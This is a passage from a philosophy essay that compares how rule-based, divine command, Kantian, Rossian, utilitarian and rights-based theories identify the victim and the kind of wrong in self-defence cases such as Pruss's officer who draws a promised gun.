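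Some compensation does not make up for any loss. Steel notes that English law awards substantial damages to a person who is wrongfully spat on, even if he is not harmed. The award expresses the wrong done to him. If the officer returns her friend's gun undamaged, she still owes him some acknowledgement that she broke her word. If the gun is yours, she might owe you an acknowledgement too. If she said only that she was sorry for wronging you, you could fairly ask what the wrong was.

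## Which moral theories can draw these distinctions

Defenders of a moral theory that starts from forbidden acts have to explain whom those acts wrong, while defenders of one that starts from what people owe one another have to explain how an act can be wrong when it wrongs nobody. All of them must be able to distinguish a murderer from an officer who draws your gun after promising you not to use it, although both act wrongly and wrong the person they threaten.

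### Theories that start from forbidden acts

The simplest theory of this kind is a list of rules, such as "do not murder" and "keep your promises". It easily distinguishes the murderer from the officer, because they break different rules, but it doesn't identify the victim. Suppose you are attacking the officer, and she shoots at you knowing that the bullet will also kill a child behind you, when she could have stepped aside and hit only you. She breaks the rule against murder. But only the danger to the child could justify killing her, so we need to know that she is murdering the child, not you.

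A defender of the list of rules can include the person in the description of the act, so that the rules forbid murdering this child. Thompson would object that the child is then only the occasion of the wrong, just as a prying man is only the occasion of a lie told to him. This may seem to make no difference to self-defence, since on either view the act is wrong because it kills the child.

The case of Consenter, who agrees to die to spare a stranger a migraine, suggests that a theory must imply that we owe the duty not to kill to the person it protects, who can release us from it. Suppose a rule forbids killing innocent people whether or not they consent. Killer's act is then wrong because it kills Consenter, just as a murder is wrong because it kills its victim. Yet Enforcer may not kill Killer to prevent it, and the best explanation is that Consenter has given up his claim. Someone who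 thinks that nobody can validly consent to being killed will reject the verdict about Enforcer, so this case gives them no reason to accept that the duty is owed to the victim.

Divine command theory, on which acts are wrong because God forbids them, has a similar problem. *The Right Wrong-Makers* (Chappell 2020) uses Philip Stratton-Lake's principle that an act wrongs a particular person only if that person features in the explanation of why the act is wrong. On a simple divine command theory, the explanation is God's command, and human suffering matters only because God tells us to relieve it. The murderer and the officer who breaks an oath to God would then both wrong God, and neither would wrong the person at gunpoint. Chappell mentions another version, on which we should care about whatever God cares about. A believer could also hold that God gives people claims against one another.

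Chappell distinguishes two explanations of why an act is wrong. A *criterial* explanation gives the property that all wrong acts share, such as failing Kant's universal-law test, which asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. A *ground-level* explanation gives the feature that makes a particular act wrong, such as the fact that it harms Joe. Chappell uses this distinction to answer the objection that, because Kant's test mentions no particular person, the victim of every wrong is something like abstract Reason. Kicking Joe's left shin is wrong for the same reason as kicking his right shin, but kicking Jane is wrong for a different reason, because Joe and Jane matter separately.

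A Kantian can therefore say that the murderer's act is wrong because it kills his victim. Chappell leaves the details to future work. Kantians would have to show that killing the victim is what makes the murderer's principle fail the test, and that the promise-breaker's principle fails for a different reason.

John Rawls's account of promising shows how easily a theory can fail to explain why a wrong is done to its victim in particular. Rawls derives the duty to keep promises from the fairness of doing one's part in a practice one benefits from. As Thompson reports, A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected that everyone in the practice can then make the same charge against someone who breaks a promise. The officer's friend would have no more complaint than anyone else who makes promises. Thompson thinks Rawls could easily reply by distinguishing practices that bind people to one another from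 practices, such as recycling, that serve a public good. That reply would solve the problem, but only by making it part of the practice that promises are owed to someone.

### Ross's duties and utilitarianism

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises and not to harm people, each of which can be outweighed by others. His theory identifies both who is wronged and the kind of wrong. The murderer breaches a duty not to harm his victim, and the officer breaches a duty to keep her word to her friend.

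Ross's theory also handles the engineer who swore not to touch the switch. We can set aside her oath and ask whether the duty not to harm the workman would still outweigh the duty to save the five. But Ross's followers have to add that your attack removes the officer's duty not to harm you. If that duty were merely outweighed when she shot you, you would have a complaint, as the workman does.

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. It seems to have no place for victims, and Nelson (2015) argues in *What the Utilitarian Cannot Think* that it has none. His example is the camera crews at a New York airport who, after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, filmed a mother collapsing as she learned that her daughter's plane had gone down. A utilitarian can say that the filming was wrong and caused pain, but not that the crews wronged *her*, because in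 utilitarianism every offence is against total welfare or something equally general.

Chappell replied in *Wronging for Utilitarians* (2015) that a utilitarian can treat each person's welfare as a separate good, so that someone who gives a person's welfare too little weight wrongs that person. Chappell adds that utilitarianism is basically Ross's theory with only the duties to help and not to harm, weighted equally. So if Ross can explain how one person wrongs another, a utilitarian can too. Nelson had objected that on this view an act wrongs everyone it leaves worse off. Chappell partly accepts this, because an agent who knows that unduly harming Bob will also unduly harm Claire plausibly wrongs them both.

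The 2020 paper illustrates the view with three ways of wrongly harming you to benefit someone else. If the benefit is smaller than your loss, I wrong you. If it is larger, but I could have benefited a third person even more, I wrong the third person, not you. If the only better alternative was to create a happy new person, I act wrongly but wrong nobody.

Chappell is right that utilitarians can speak of wronging a person, but their notion is little help with self-defence. On their view, the only way to wrong someone is to undervalue her welfare. A man who gives scarce medicine to a patient who needs it less, leaving a woman to die, therefore wrongs her in the same way as a man who poisons her. Most people think she may kill the poisoner to save herself but may not kill the man with the medicine.

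Utilitarians also have difficulty with attackers, whose welfare counts as much as anyone's. On their view, a woman who can escape two murderers only by killing both seems to undervalue their lives, and so to wrong them. A utilitarian can reply that the murderers would kill again, or that allowing self-defence discourages murder. But then whether she may kill them depends on these further effects.

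Chappell thinks that testing utilitarians with wrongs that only deontologists recognise begs the question. The objection is fair, and Pruss claimed only that a *deontology* must be fine-grained. If the officer returns her friend's gun undamaged and he never finds out, a utilitarian may say that she did nothing wrong. On that view, Pruss's example contains no wrongful threat.

### Theories that start from what people owe one another

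Thompson imagines someone who could kill Sylvia to move up a waiting list for law school, to save five patients with her organs, or to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. According to common sense, each killing would be wrong, and Thompson thinks the reason is a duty that holds between the agent and Sylvia and largely excludes everyone else. R. Jay Wallace and Stephen Darwall also treat relations between people as central to morality. Wallace thinks other people's interests matter as possible grounds for claims they have against us, while Darwall emphasises that we are accountable to one another.

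Theories of this kind include the idea of a victim from the start, but their defenders must explain acts that seem wrong without wronging anyone, such as Alma's depletion of resources. Thompson accepts that such acts exist. He holds that justice is the virtue concerned with what we owe to others, and that it is not the only virtue. He cites Joseph Raz's argument that it would be a strong and implausible claim to deny that people can act wrongly without wronging anybody. The drawback is that a theory of what we owe to one another then covers only part of morality.

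A more ambitious theorist could look for someone to whom we owe each duty. Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* (2017) offers a *contractualist* account, which bases duties on the complaints that people in different positions could make. We owe a duty to whoever occupies the position whose complaint justifies it. A promise, for example, creates the positions of promisor, promisee and third party. Promisees typically have an interest in assurance, and their complaint outweighs those of the other two, so the promisor owes it to the promisee to keep the promise.

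Jonker does not extend this to Alma, but one could try. Whichever policy she chooses, someone will occupy the position of a person living several centuries from now, so perhaps she wrongs whoever that is. It is harder to find anyone in a suitable position when someone cuts down an ancient tree that nobody owns or will ever visit.

Pruss remarks that self-defence requires fine distinctions even if not every wrong act wrongs someone. This matters most to people who believe in wrongs without victims, because they might otherwise have treated wronging as a secondary idea, useful mainly for deciding who should get an apology.

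Philosophers who think that every wrong act has a victim cannot draw these distinctions just by identifying the victim. Molina, in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, a review of Cornell's 2025 book, lists Darwall and Wallace among those who hold that wronging someone always violates that person's rights. On their view, if the officer wrongs you by drawing your gun, she violates one of your rights, but one would still have to show that it is not your right to life.

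### Interests, control and the right to life

Rights theorists disagree about what makes a claim yours. On the *interest theory*, which Raz holds, a claim is yours if one of your interests justifies the matching duty. On the *will theory*, a claim is yours if you control the matching duty, for example because you can waive or enforce it. Both theories face objections, and *Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* (2025) describes the debate as a stalemate. One objection to the interest theory is that a duty can benefit people who aren't owed it. The will theory is challenged by cases where people seem to be owed duties they can't control.

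An interest theorist can say that the officer's promise protects your interest in assurance about your gun, whereas the right to life protects your interest in staying alive. The relevant interest is the one that justifies the duty, not the one that a breach harms, so the promise is still only about a gun even if you die because the officer breaks it.

A will theorist can separate the two claims by asking whether you could waive one and keep the other. You could let the officer use your gun without letting her kill you, or consent to die but insist that she use another gun. The test works even when two claims forbid the same act. If the officer had promised you to leave any shooting to her partner, you could release her from that promise and keep your right to life. Philosophers who reject the will theory can still use the test. According to the online law journal Jotwell, Cornell counts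 the power to waive the matching duty as a characteristic feature of having a right.

As a full account of rights, however, the will theory has trouble with the right to life. A newborn cannot waive or enforce rights, so on a strict version of the theory she has none, and Pruss's condition would not allow anyone to kill a murderer to save her. A will theorist could say that her parents control her rights on her behalf, but they surely cannot waive her right not to be murdered.

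Neither theory alone explains why attackers lose their protection. Your interest in living is as great while you attack the officer as after you surrender, and you do not waive your right by attacking her.

Jonker thinks the two theories need not compete, because they can serve different purposes. Something similar may be true of self-defence. The victim's interest in living explains why a murderer violates a weighty right, and Consenter's control over his right explains why Killer does not.

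Fornaroli (2025), in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, doubts that an interest theory can explain why violating a right *always* wrongs its holder. In the imaginary rich country of Scandia, citizens have a legal right to receive enough money on their eighteenth birthday to live comfortably for life. Someone refused the money seems to be wronged. Yet a country without such a right would not be morally at fault, so the interest in lifelong comfort is not strong enough to create a duty by itself. Fornaroli asks whether the word "right" has some "moral magic" that makes it a wrong to frustrate such an interest.

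Fornaroli argues that disappointed expectations do not explain why violating a right wrongs the person who holds it. In Fornaroli's example, a man promises his dying father that he will give the father's fossils to a friend, then keeps them. The man seems to wrong his father in a way he does not wrong the friend, even if only the friend expected anything. People's need for a reliable system of rights does not explain the wrong either, because one violation barely weakens the system, and any damage affects everybody who relies on it, not just the person whose right was violated.

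These objections do not affect the right to life. Fornaroli grants that an interest theory works when the interest is weighty enough to create a duty without any convention, as the interest in staying alive surely is. They matter more for the officer's friend, who has only a slight interest in which gun the officer draws. If the duty to keep promises depends on convention, an interest theorist may struggle to explain why she wrongs him.

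*Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status*, also by Fornaroli, suggests that in a society that distributes rights fairly among equals, violating even a minor right communicates disregard for the holder's equal status. This may explain why the officer wrongs her friend. But a murderer disregards his victim's equal status too, so we still need to compare interests to explain why only the murderer's victim may kill.

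The main kinds of theory then compare as follows:

| The theory starts from ... | Does it identify the victim? | Does it identify the kind of wrong? | What must its defenders do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a list of rules | Not by itself | Yes | Add to whom people owe each duty |
| God's commands | Not in the simple version | Yes, if God forbids different things | Hold that God gives people claims |
| a universal-law test | Not by itself | Not by itself | Explain why different acts fail the test |
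| Ross's several duties | Yes | Yes | Explain why an attack removes a duty |
| total welfare | Yes, on Chappell's version | No | Do without a distinct right to life |
| claims between people | Yes | Only with an account of different rights | Supply that account, and deal with wrongs that have no victim |

Utilitarianism does worst, because its defenders cannot add a basic right not to be killed without giving up the theory. They can recommend acting as if there were such a right, but only while this does the most good. The simple divine command theory and the bare universal-law test also fail as they stand, but their defenders can add to them and keep the central idea. Ross and the theorists of claims need only say more about attackers and about how rights differ.

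### Equal guilt and different permissions

Two years before he described the officer, Pruss doubted that it matters much whom an act wrongs. His example in *Wronging others* (2022) involves another Alice and Bob. Alice is about to inherit a large sum when she hears of a long-lost sibling with whom she would have to share it. She hires an assassin to kill the sibling, but the "assassin" is a police officer, who arrests her. Bob's case is the same, except that he really has a sibling, while Alice has been misinformed.

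Pruss holds that an attempt on someone's life wrongs that person even if it fails. Bob therefore wrongs his sibling, whereas Alice has no sibling to wrong, yet the two seem equally culpable. One could say that Bob's act is more wrong although he is no more culpable, and that the same is true of Carl, whose assassin is real and kills the sibling. But Pruss finds it plausible that if two people are fully culpable for what they do, the one who does the worse wrong is more culpable, which would make Bob more culpable than Alice. He tentatively concludes that all three acts are equally wrong and that violating someone's rights does not affect how wrong an act is.

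Pruss's two claims are consistent, because how wrong an act is and what others may do to stop it are different questions. Something can add nothing to the wrongness of an act and still determine whether one may kill to prevent it. Suppose Bob's assassin were real and could be stopped only by killing Bob. Bob's sibling could permissibly kill Bob, and so could a passer-by. If Alice's assassin were real, he would search for a sibling who does not exist, so nobody could permissibly kill Alice in the sibling's defence.

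That pair is not conclusive, since killing Alice would save nobody and would be wrong for that reason alone. Gabi's case is a better test. She takes aim at Jill without knowing that Jill is about to murder Bill. Gabi is as guilty as she would be if Jill were innocent, and the threat she poses is real, yet it seems that Jill may not kill her. The homeowner who reasonably mistakes a murderer's harmless twin for the murderer is not guilty, yet on most accounts the twin may defend himself if he cannot escape. So guilt is not enough to justify killing someone in self-defence, and on those accounts it is not required either.

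Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, offers a general way to separate how well or badly an agent has behaved from whether, and how seriously, the agent has wronged anybody. Lara and Ursula drive home equally drunk and put others at the same risk, but Ursula kills a child while Lara gets home without an accident. Frick holds that they are equally at fault but that Ursula has wronged somebody far more seriously. A third driver, Rita, is much drunker and therefore more at fault than Ursula, but she also gets home without hurting anyone.

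Frick discusses blame after the event, but we can apply the distinction beforehand. While Ursula's car is heading for the child, a passer-by may use force against her that he may not use against Rita on an empty road. The distinction also helps with proportionality. If violating a right does not make an act more wrong, we can still measure proportionate force by how seriously the act would wrong the person it threatens, though not by how wrong the act is.

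However, Frick's notion of wronging is too broad to replace Pruss's condition. He thinks a person who pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save an enormous number of people may act permissibly and still wrong him, because the man was not required to agree. The engineer wrongs the workman in this sense too. But Frick notes that a person can be permitted to refuse such a sacrifice without being permitted to prevent it by any means necessary, so wronging in his sense does not settle whether the workman may kill.

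Guilt and wronging are harder to separate for anyone who defines wronging by the agent's attitude. Fornaroli holds that we wrong people when we show them inadequate concern, and Chappell's utilitarian holds that we wrong them when we undervalue their interests. The homeowner, who has every reason to think that the twin is a murderer, may do neither. If so, she does not wrong him, and he may not defend himself if self-defence is permissible only against someone who wrongs the defender. Ferzan would accept this result because she thinks liability requires blame, but most other theorists would not.

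Chappell also considers an agent who harms two people to secure a benefit that would justify harming either one but not both. If the agent gives one person's loss its full weight and ignores the other's, Chappell is inclined to say that he wrongs only the person he ignores. Suppose an engineer turns a trolley onto two workmen to save three people, when saving three would justify killing one but not two. She gives the first workman's death its full weight and ignores the second's. It is hard to believe that only the second workman may defend himself.
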